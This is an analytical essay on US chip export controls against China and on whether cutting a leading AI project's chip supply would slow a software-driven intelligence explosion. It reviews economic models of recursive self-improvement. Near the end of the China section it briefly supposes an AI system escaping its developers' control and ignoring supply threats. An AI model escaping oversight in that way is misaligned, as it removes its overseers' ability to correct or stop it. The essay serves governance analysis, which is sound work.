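If withholding chips hurts developers most where chips are already scarce, the effect should be visible in China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since October 2022, and those companies have wanted far more chips than they could legally buy. These controls are the closest real-world test of a supply cut against capable AI developers, although officials designed them out of concern about China's military, not about an AI escaping control.

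### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the first controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The bureau began requiring licenses for advanced chips, parts going into Chinese supercomputers and advanced chipmaking tools. It would normally refuse licenses for tools going to Chinese-owned factories that made modern processors.

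The chip rule covered only chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips. Nvidia complied by selling the H800, which had slower data links and which DeepSeek used for V3. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the bureau came to believe that such chips were nearly as good for training as the ones it had restricted.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped using link speed as a test, as its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains. A chip now needed a license if it exceeded a limit on either total performance or *performance density*, which is performance divided by the area of the silicon. Without the density limit, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips that each stayed under the performance limit and together did the work of a large one. Officials told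 Export Compliance Daily that the new rule would cover the H800. The rule took effect in November 2023, so Nvidia had been free to sell near-equivalents of its best chips for almost 13 months.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates at about 15% of the H100's speed but has faster memory. The faster memory makes it well suited to running models, because a chip has to read a model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter (Nvidia, 2025). The government reversed the decision about three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025).

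In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the H800, in return for a 25% fee to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau would judge applications for such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. Exports of a product could not exceed half of its American sales, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

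The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by May 11 the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 chips, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approved chips would have at least as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, about half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Few of the H200s arrived. In July the official in charge told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the three months to October 25, about 2% of its data-center revenue, and then stopped. Beijing was also holding up imports to push companies toward Chinese chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)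 cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion pays for only about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the waiting chips as sold, or the reported number is too high.

### How computing power still reached China

Some companies bought chips before the rules began. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, got its 10,000 A100s in 2021. Buyers could also stock up whenever Washington seemed likely to tighten the rules, which may partly explain why Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in about ten weeks. At roughly $12,000 a chip, that is about 380,000 H20s. Together they have the computing power of only 57,000 H100s, but for running models they are equivalent to more than that.

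Estimates of smuggling are much less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Chips sold under license may also have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) alleges that some of Nvidia's license applications relied on intermediaries that were possible smuggling fronts. The allegation does not establish that they were fronts, and it comes from a committee whose chairman wants tighter controls.

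Renting chips abroad was simpler because, for years, the bureau's guidance was that a company providing computing power was not exporting anything (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A Chinese laboratory could therefore use chips in Malaysia or Indonesia that nobody could legally ship to Shanghai. There is no good public estimate of how much computing power was rented this way. In one case from 2025, The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to an Indonesian data center that planned to serve a Shanghai company. Together, those chips have more than twice the computing power of the cluster that trained V3.

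The US government did not restrict chip rental until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A data center anywhere in the world now needs a license to give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Sites that share work are counted together. The limit is still generous, since 750 H100s could repeat V3's entire final run in about five months.

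The BIS interim final rule on remote GPU access comes closer to a shutdown than any earlier control. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips that have been running abroad for years can need a new authorization if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. Data centers that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a license. Those that don't get one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government can't switch the machines off, so it threatens to cut their owner's supply of chips. This works on a company that expects to need more American chips. Both articles also question parts of the rule's legal basis, so courts may narrow it.

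Chinese factories supply the rest of the laboratories' chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's leading chip then had about four-fifths of an H100's calculating speed, so the year's output would equal at most 160,000 H100s. Kessler had a reason to make the controls look effective, so his estimate may have been low, but even twice that output would have been less than a fifth of what OpenAI alone was using by December.

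### What the shortage did to Chinese laboratories

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He also guessed that Chinese laboratories needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods and data were less efficient. DeepSeek's release of V3 five months later overturned much of that guess, but the company's later behavior supports his claim about chips and money.

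The H800's slow links measurably reduced the capacity left for computation. DeepSeek wrote in its V3 report that it used 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to move data. It would have needed some of those units for this on an unrestricted H100 too, so the loss caused by the export rule was less than 15%.

DeepSeek stated in its report on V3.2, a successor released in December 2025, that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. The company planned to fix this with more pre-training compute. This fits the results from V3 and R1, where clever training brought reasoning close to the frontier at low cost but breadth of knowledge still seemed to depend on scale.

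Replacing Nvidia's chips also proved difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training, kept Huawei's for running the model, and missed its planned release date. This may be the failed mid-2025 run that Chinese reporters later described. DeepSeek has since planned a site with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, so it evidently either thinks the problems can be solved or expects to use many of the chips to serve customers.

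The controls may have hurt Chinese laboratories' ability to serve customers more than their research. In February 2025, at the height of R1's popularity, DeepSeek stopped developers from adding credit to their accounts for nearly three weeks because it was short of servers. This does not prove that the controls were responsible, since Anthropic has also had more demand than it could meet. But Anthropic could relieve its shortage by renting another company's supercomputer, an option DeepSeek did not have in China.

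### How far behind, and what the gap means

CAISI, the US government's testing body, put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in 2026. In January 2026, Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests and found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, were four to eight months behind closed ones. That is a different comparison, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

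All three estimates give the lag in months. If the controls held Chinese laboratories to a fixed fraction of American compute, we would expect that lag to stay the same for years, so a constant lag does not show that the controls had no effect.

Suppose a follower always has 1/k of the leader's training compute and can use the same algorithms. If the leader's compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithms improve by a factor r, the leader's effective compute grows by r × g. The follower reaches the leader's present level after L years, where

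(r × g)^L = k, so L = ln k / ln(r × g).

The table uses the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite, and fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs.

| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Lag |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 months |
| 1/5 | 8 months |
| 1/10 | 11 months |
| 1/40 | 18 months |

A steady fivefold compute disadvantage would therefore produce a lag of about eight months. Each further halving of the follower's compute would add a little over three months. By this reckoning, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute stays less than a year behind, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls so quickly.

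V4-Pro's pre-training took less than a tenth of the compute used for Grok 3, an American model from a year earlier. Based on the table, DeepSeek would be at least 11 months behind, but CAISI found a lag of eight months. Copying could explain the difference, but so could the table's assumptions. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho's follow-up study found, a tenfold compute disadvantage gives a lag of just under nine months.

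### Learning from better-supplied laboratories

A laboratory short of chips can train on the answers of a model that someone else paid to build. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

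These exchanges contain little text, but a model learns far more from good examples than from the same amount of ordinary text. If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million would total 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 good examples to make other companies' small models much better at reasoning, and MiniMax allegedly took 16 times as many from Claude. A laboratory that trains on such answers gets part of the benefit of the experiments and reinforcement learning that produced them.

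Anthropic's accusation explains less about DeepSeek. The alleged 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than the 5.3 million answers that R1-Zero generated for its own training. But 150,000 exchanges aimed at one weakness could help substantially, and Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected.

Anthropic, which competes with these companies and favors strict chip controls, presented the finding as an argument for such controls. It argued that distillation on this scale also requires chips, so a shortage limits copying as well as training. That is true of the largest efforts, but the fine-tuning itself can take little compute, as it did for the small models trained on R1's outputs.

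Chinese laboratories also relied on the results of other laboratories' compute in ways that nobody calls theft. They used the transformer and followed OpenAI in training models to reason at length, and the web text DeepSeek trained on already contained answers from OpenAI's models. This open borrowing probably mattered more than fraudulent accounts did, at least up to R1. Nobody has measured either effect, because that would require training a model as good as V3 without any text or ideas that came from the leading laboratories.

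### Whether the controls worked

People who think the controls failed cite DeepSeek's reasoning model, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 and was released twenty-seven months after the first rules. Scarcity may even have helped Chinese companies, by forcing engineers to find ways to save compute that richer laboratories overlooked, and by giving Huawei customers it would otherwise have lost to Nvidia.

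DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, good chips that the 2022 rules had allowed. The two models therefore show that the first version of the controls had a gap, but they can't show that a laboratory would do well without good chips.

Those who think the controls worked cite the gap in computing power. China had 15% of the supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' data, while the United States had 75%. Nvidia and AMD's applications to sell 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies would have bought far more, even if some applicants asked for more than they needed. That many H200s would have about twice the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Chinese laboratories have also remained behind, despite having many talented researchers and a strong incentive to catch up.

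But some of the Chinese lag would probably exist without the controls, because money was also short. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, and it could not have afforded a fleet of chips like OpenAI's even if it had been allowed to buy one. DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026. The French company Mistral could buy any chip Nvidia sold, yet by the end of 2025 it was no closer to the frontier than DeepSeek was.

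These causes cannot be cleanly separated because we cannot observe how the same Chinese companies would have done with free access to chips. The rules also changed every year or so, Beijing added its own import limits, and nobody knows how many chips were smuggled in or how much computing power companies rented abroad. The effects are also delayed. A model released in early 2025 reflects purchases made in 2023, so its quality is little evidence of what later rules did.

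The evidence best supports the conclusion that the controls substantially reduced the amount of computing in China but only modestly reduced the quality of its best models. Chinese laboratories fell behind and borrowed, as the continuous view predicts. They also stayed, on average, within a year of companies with many times their hardware, which weakens the case for trying to stop an AI project by refusing it chips.

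### From Chinese laboratories to a leading project

The US government was slow to close gaps in its controls. Nvidia could sell near-equivalents of its best chips for about a year, and could sell the H20 without a license for well over a year after that. The government took four years to act on rented computing. Byrnes thinks a new kind of AI could go from unimpressive to superintelligent in two years or less. At that speed, a government would have no time to correct a comparable gap in its rules.

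A government that wanted to restrain one American company might not need such complicated rules. Washington was trying to keep strong chips out of a whole country while selling it weaker ones, so it needed thresholds, which Nvidia could design around. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that when Trump defended the policy in November 2026, he called selling the less advanced chips "a good thing". To restrain a single company, the government could order suppliers to deliver nothing to it. The company's data centers are at known addresses, mostly in the United States, and hiding several hundred thousand smuggled chips there would be much harder than spreading them across China.

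The political obstacles would be at least as large. The Biden administration's last major rule, in January 2025, would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and within four months the next administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. An American AI developer has more influence in Washington than DeepSeek, and its suppliers would lose one of their largest customers if it were cut off.

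A leading project would also start with far more hardware. The controls gave Chinese companies years of warning, but most of them had few chips and could only buy what was left on the market. If OpenAI saw a supply cut coming, it could order early and sign rental contracts, and it would have enough machines for many more training runs when the cut began.

However, a leading project has nobody ahead of it to copy. If it lost its chip suppliers, it would have to make its own discoveries on a fixed stock of chips, so the short lag of Chinese models probably understates how much the loss would slow it.

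The people running Chinese laboratories also behaved like ordinary businesspeople. They applied for licenses and signed leases, and in 2026 they left valuable chips in Hong Kong because their own government had not let the chips in. Even the smugglers wanted money and feared prison. The United States now tries to control chips it has already sold by threatening to cut off future supplies. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control might not respond to that threat or wait for permission.

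## Estimates of self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips

Human researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would probably slow down over time, because they would find the easiest improvements first. AI researchers might avoid this slowdown, because each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more of them, or better ones, which could then find the next gain sooner. If this feedback is strong enough, the result is software-only acceleration, and cutting the supply of chips would do little to slow progress.

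Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen once AI could do all the work of human AI researchers. They expect that a company could then run orders of magnitude more artificial researchers than there are leading human ones. To judge whether progress would keep accelerating, they compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown, and find that software has probably improved faster. If that pattern held, each round of improvements would add more research capacity than the next round needs.

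They see two main obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. They think more efficient algorithms could shorten both the experiments and the training runs. If so, governments that track only chips would soon no longer know how capable the leading systems were, and would also have to monitor companies' research and internal AI systems. Most of the later argument is about the first obstacle.

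### How well researchers can replace chips

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, and a laboratory responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are *complements*, and the scarce input limits output. At zero, the laboratory needs them in fixed proportions, as a carmaker needs one engine for each car body.

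The usual formula for research effort F is

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is research compute, L is research labor (human or artificial), γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity. Take equal weights and start with one unit of each input, so that F is 1. Then AI multiplies the labor by 100 while the chips stay the same.

- If σ is 2, the inputs are substitutes and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 30. With 10,000 times the labor, F rises to about 2,550.
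- If σ is 0.5, they are complements and F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98. With 10,000 times the labor, F is still just under 2.

Ideas also get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two effects in an equation for how fast the quality of algorithms, A, improves:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ.

Here θ is a constant, φ is below 1 if proportional gains get harder as algorithms improve, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. When labor and compute are substitutes, progress accelerates without limit if φ + λ exceeds 1, which earlier studies of software research find possible. When they are complements, fixed compute caps F, so φ alone would have to exceed 1. If it did, a constant number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider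 fairly implausible. Whether software alone can produce an acceleration therefore depends heavily on whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data covered staff numbers, wages, compute prices and compute use. As compute became cheaper relative to staff, compute per employee rose more than proportionally. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes.

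They then assumed that a laboratory wants experiments close in size to its best models, since small ones can mislead. In place of total research compute, they used the number of these experiments the laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers and frontier experiments would be almost perfect complements.

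A simplified example shows why the answer reverses. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a calculation falls tenfold, and frontier training runs become 100 times larger. A laboratory that keeps running the same number of frontier experiments per researcher now uses 100 times the compute per researcher. If compute is measured in calculations, use rose a hundredfold in response to a tenfold fall in price, which gives an elasticity of 2. The same behavior gives an elasticity of zero if compute is measured in frontier experiments, because each experiment now costs ten times as much and the laboratory still runs as many per researcher.

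The data can't settle which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute across most of the period, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their dataset, and the second estimate depends on whether staff numbers moved with relative prices. Epoch AI later estimated that about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was used outside the final runs of released models. An error in the assumed ratio would distort the estimate only if the true ratio had changed over the decade. The staff numbers also include people who aren't involved in research.

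Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with fewer years, with DeepMind alone and with other methods. The frontier-experiment estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13. The other estimate varied more, and fell to 0.89 when they priced compute differently. They describe that result as similar to the rest, but it is below 1, which indicates complements.

If raw calculations were what mattered, taking account of the size of frontier models should not have changed the estimate, but it changed the estimate a great deal. This is some evidence for the frontier measure, and so for complements, but it is weak because it rests on 27 observations that involve a lot of guesswork.

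If the second estimate is right, cutting off a project's supply of new chips would work well against automated research. The project could run as many frontier experiments as before if it stopped making its models bigger, but a million artificial researchers would get little more out of those experiments than its human staff did.

### Davidson's case that compute may not bind

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report with Eth, answers the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first considers the case where compute and researchers are complements. With equal weights and fixed compute, an unlimited supply of researchers can multiply the pace of research by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two.

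| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible speed-up with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.71 | 6× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.87 | about 100× |
| 0.91 | about 1,000× |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Critics at Epoch AI had cited an estimated elasticity of about 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that at this value a software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson finds the implied top speed hard to believe. He argues that trillions of superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimize every piece of code. He thinks they would surely speed progress up more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold, which puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. This range rests on an intuition about an extreme case, not a measurement, as he more or less concedes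 when he says that a skeptic could accept a low top speed.

Davidson also doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of faster or cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, because businesses reorganize around whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganize research in days or weeks.

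These are good reasons to doubt the manufacturing figure, but doubt alone doesn't show that the true value is higher. A formula untested across such a range could also be too optimistic. The point about clever researchers is stronger, because choosing better experiments saves chips directly.

Davidson's most important argument is that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level, so its supply of experiments can grow on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't help with frontier experiments, because the same gain also makes the frontier model better and the number of frontier experiments the laboratory can run stays the same. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments.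 He adds that the number of frontier-sized experiments the world could run fell a good deal over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total stock of chips. If those experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

That last argument has two weaknesses. The number of researchers grew quickly in those years, which could have hidden a slowdown. The MIT experiments also suggest that much of the decade's measured progress came from using a few older ideas in ever larger training runs, and a project with fixed chips would not progress that way.

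Finally, Davidson notes that a laboratory needs only one route that works. It might learn from small experiments, generate better training data, or write better software around an existing model. The compute objection holds only if a shortage of chips blocks every route.

He concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an acceleration early but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (chips times the efficiency of the algorithms) at least 100,000-fold within a year. He says that within his preferred range the exact elasticity makes little difference until research labor has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, because by the formula above, a thousandfold increase in labor already multiplies the pace by 32 if the elasticity is 1 but only by 10 if it is 0.83.

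### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and a colleague, simulates these ideas. The simulation begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds compute constant from then on. Constant compute describes a supply cut exactly, though it would be a cautious assumption in other contexts.

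| Amount of AI progress, at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, or a thousandfold increase in effective compute. All four figures apply only after the company has fully automated its research, so they are not forecasts for any particular year.

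The results depend on three main guesses. The first is how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. Forethought puts this at between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. The estimates behind that median come from surveys, interviews and a simple economic model, and most are higher than 8. They range from 5 to 28 times, apart from one of 417 for more capable AI.

The second, called r, is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which Forethought guesses is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude.

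Forethought's estimate of r starts from computer vision, where software doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Allowing for smarter models and better post-training raises the estimate to 4. Holding experimental compute constant lowers it to 3, and accounting for the loss of ideas that work only on larger hardware lowers it to 1.7. A final allowance for ideas getting harder to find leaves a median of 1.2. The two hardware corrections, which correspond to the effects of a chip supply cut on research, remove more than half of the estimate of 4. Somewhat larger corrections would bring r below 1.

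Forethought based the second of these corrections on image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of performance, rather than every nine months. Its later calculation from the MIT results gives a similar ratio for language models, though the correction may need to be larger for a project that already has the transformer.

Even at the median, the acceleration is gentle. Each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before, and this reduction shrinks as software nears its limits. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump. The simulation also assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. Its range for the initial jump allows for some shortage of chips, but the simulation doesn't let that shortage get worse as the number of AI researchers grows.

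### Two calibrations from 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough research work for economists to ask whether the loop was already sustaining itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, derived a test. Progress accelerates with no growth in chips or human staff if

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI ability) > 1.

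The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of all research inputs. Both are assumed to grow threefold a year, so the return is 1. The effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI ability, measured on Epoch AI's index of general ability, is estimated at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

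To see how close reality came, they used Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the staff would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive.

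The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate because it comes from the staff's own impressions. The figure also covers only the part of research that people do. If staff account for a third of research costs, as one estimate they cite suggests, and chips for most of the rest, a fourfold gain for the staff raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

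The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it is based on algorithms improving threefold a year. If they improve sixfold, as Ho's follow-up study found, the threshold drops to a little over 9%, or to 7% at Ho's own guess of tenfold. Comparing 9% with 15% therefore doesn't prove much by itself. The lower estimate of 3% stays below the threshold at all these rates, so the conclusion that research was not yet sustaining its own acceleration seems right. But these are averages over a year or more, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point has been growing.

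In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. He objects to models in which enough first-year computer science students could outdo the best AI researcher. In his model, capability and efficiency both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and get less done on each.

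Each kind of progress needs a return above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold) and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of the longest tasks that models complete half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long a skilled person needs, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that humans still do. From these figures he calculates a return of 3.45.

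Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. He warns that the 49% is not a probability, because it only reflects the ranges he chose. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Accelerations occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where it was slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

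Progress could also be slow with a return barely above 1. At a return of 1.07, a tenfold increase in all the research ever done would raise the growth rate by about 17% in the long run. That would count as self-sustaining acceleration, but a supply cut could still delay it considerably.

For leverage, the main difference between the two studies is how they treat chips. The only compute in Tadepalli's model runs AI researchers. He says he leaves out compute for training and experiments, and calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His efficiency return credits staff growth with gains that a growing number of experiments also helped produce. Cunningham and colleagues count compute among the research inputs and put the growth of total inputs at threefold a year. Replacing his figure with theirs lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.84, and progress no longer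 accelerates at his central estimates.

So the 49% is evidence about whether AI can take over human research work, but the effect of a supply cut depends on whether that work can also make up for missing chips. Tadepalli's model also has gaps that could make it underestimate self-improvement, since it leaves out AI with better research judgment than any human and never allows research to become fully automated.

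Cunningham and colleagues also describe a loop that Tadepalli leaves out, in which better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips produce better AI. They say such loops already operate within individual companies. A supply cut breaks this loop because the company can't buy more chips, however much it earns. That leaves only the software loop, which by their calculation was not strong enough in 2026.

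### What AI has saved so far

There is some direct evidence of AI getting more out of existing hardware. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, had found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%, as Whitfill and Wu note. A project under a supply cut would need this kind of gain, because it takes no new chips. But if ordinary progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, a project would need about 110 such savings a year to match it, or one every three days or so.

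Results on narrower problems look more impressive. In developers' own tests, including Anthropic's, AI systems generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, such as making a piece of code run faster, but did poorly on complex debugging. Speed-ups in training code are easy to check, so they are well suited to automation, but the possible gains are limited. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, rewriting it can at most double that speed.

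Cunningham and colleagues describe a related limit. Suppose half of a project's compute goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one it can't. Even if AI cut the first process's compute to zero, the project would only double its efficiency, and progress would then stall until someone improved the other half. They expect growth spurts of this kind. An AI could set off several of them, and research as a whole still might not keep accelerating.

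The broader measures come mostly from the companies. Besides the fourfold gain its staff reported, Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude with its own researchers at choosing the next step in a research project, and said that its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, and both companies benefit from seeming to be ahead. Technical workers surveyed by METR, who also relied on their own impressions, reported a gain of between 1.4-fold and twofold.

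OpenAI's figure also shows that artificial researchers occupy chips. With a fixed stock, running them leaves fewer chips for experiments unless the company diverts chips from serving customers.

Anthropic studied its own pace more systematically in September 2026. It sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each, as Tadepalli describes. It also reported that month that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. This finding is also a self-report, but it is somewhat more believable because it runs against the company's interest in appearing to have the most useful AI. Large gains for individual engineers had evidently not yet produced equally large gains for the laboratory, even though new chips kept arriving.

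### How fast is fast enough

Suppose a project needs to multiply its effective compute by 1,000 to reach some dangerous level of ability. Normally its compute triples each year and its algorithms also improve threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold a year. Now let AI researchers make algorithms improve s times as fast as usual. The time needed is

- with new chips: ln(1,000) / (ln(3) × (s + 1)) years
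- under a supply cut: ln(1,000) / (ln(3) × s) years.

The cut therefore lengthens the wait by a fraction 1/s.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Time with new chips | Time under a supply cut | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As usual | 38 months | 75 months | 38 months |
| 2× | 25 months | 38 months | 13 months |
| 4× | 15 months | 19 months | 4 months |
| 8× | 8.4 months | 9.4 months | 1 month |
| 32× | 2.3 months | 2.4 months | 2 days |

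AI must at least double the pace of algorithmic progress for a project under a supply cut to reach the same gain as soon as an ordinary project with all the chips it wants. Even then, the cut would give outsiders about a year more than leaving the project alone. Forethought's median estimate for the start of fully automated research is eight times the usual pace, at which outsiders gain only a month. For the 100,000-fold gain Davidson considers, every time in the table is two-thirds longer.

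The table favors the project by assuming that a cut doesn't slow the research itself. If progress at a fixed hardware scale is only 1.57-fold a year, as Dwarkesh Patel and Han measured, AI would have to speed it up almost fivefold to make up for the missing chips. New chips would also have allowed more experiments. If the pace of research rose in proportion to the chips available, the project in the 8× row would have finished in a little over six months without the cut, and the delay would be three months instead of one.

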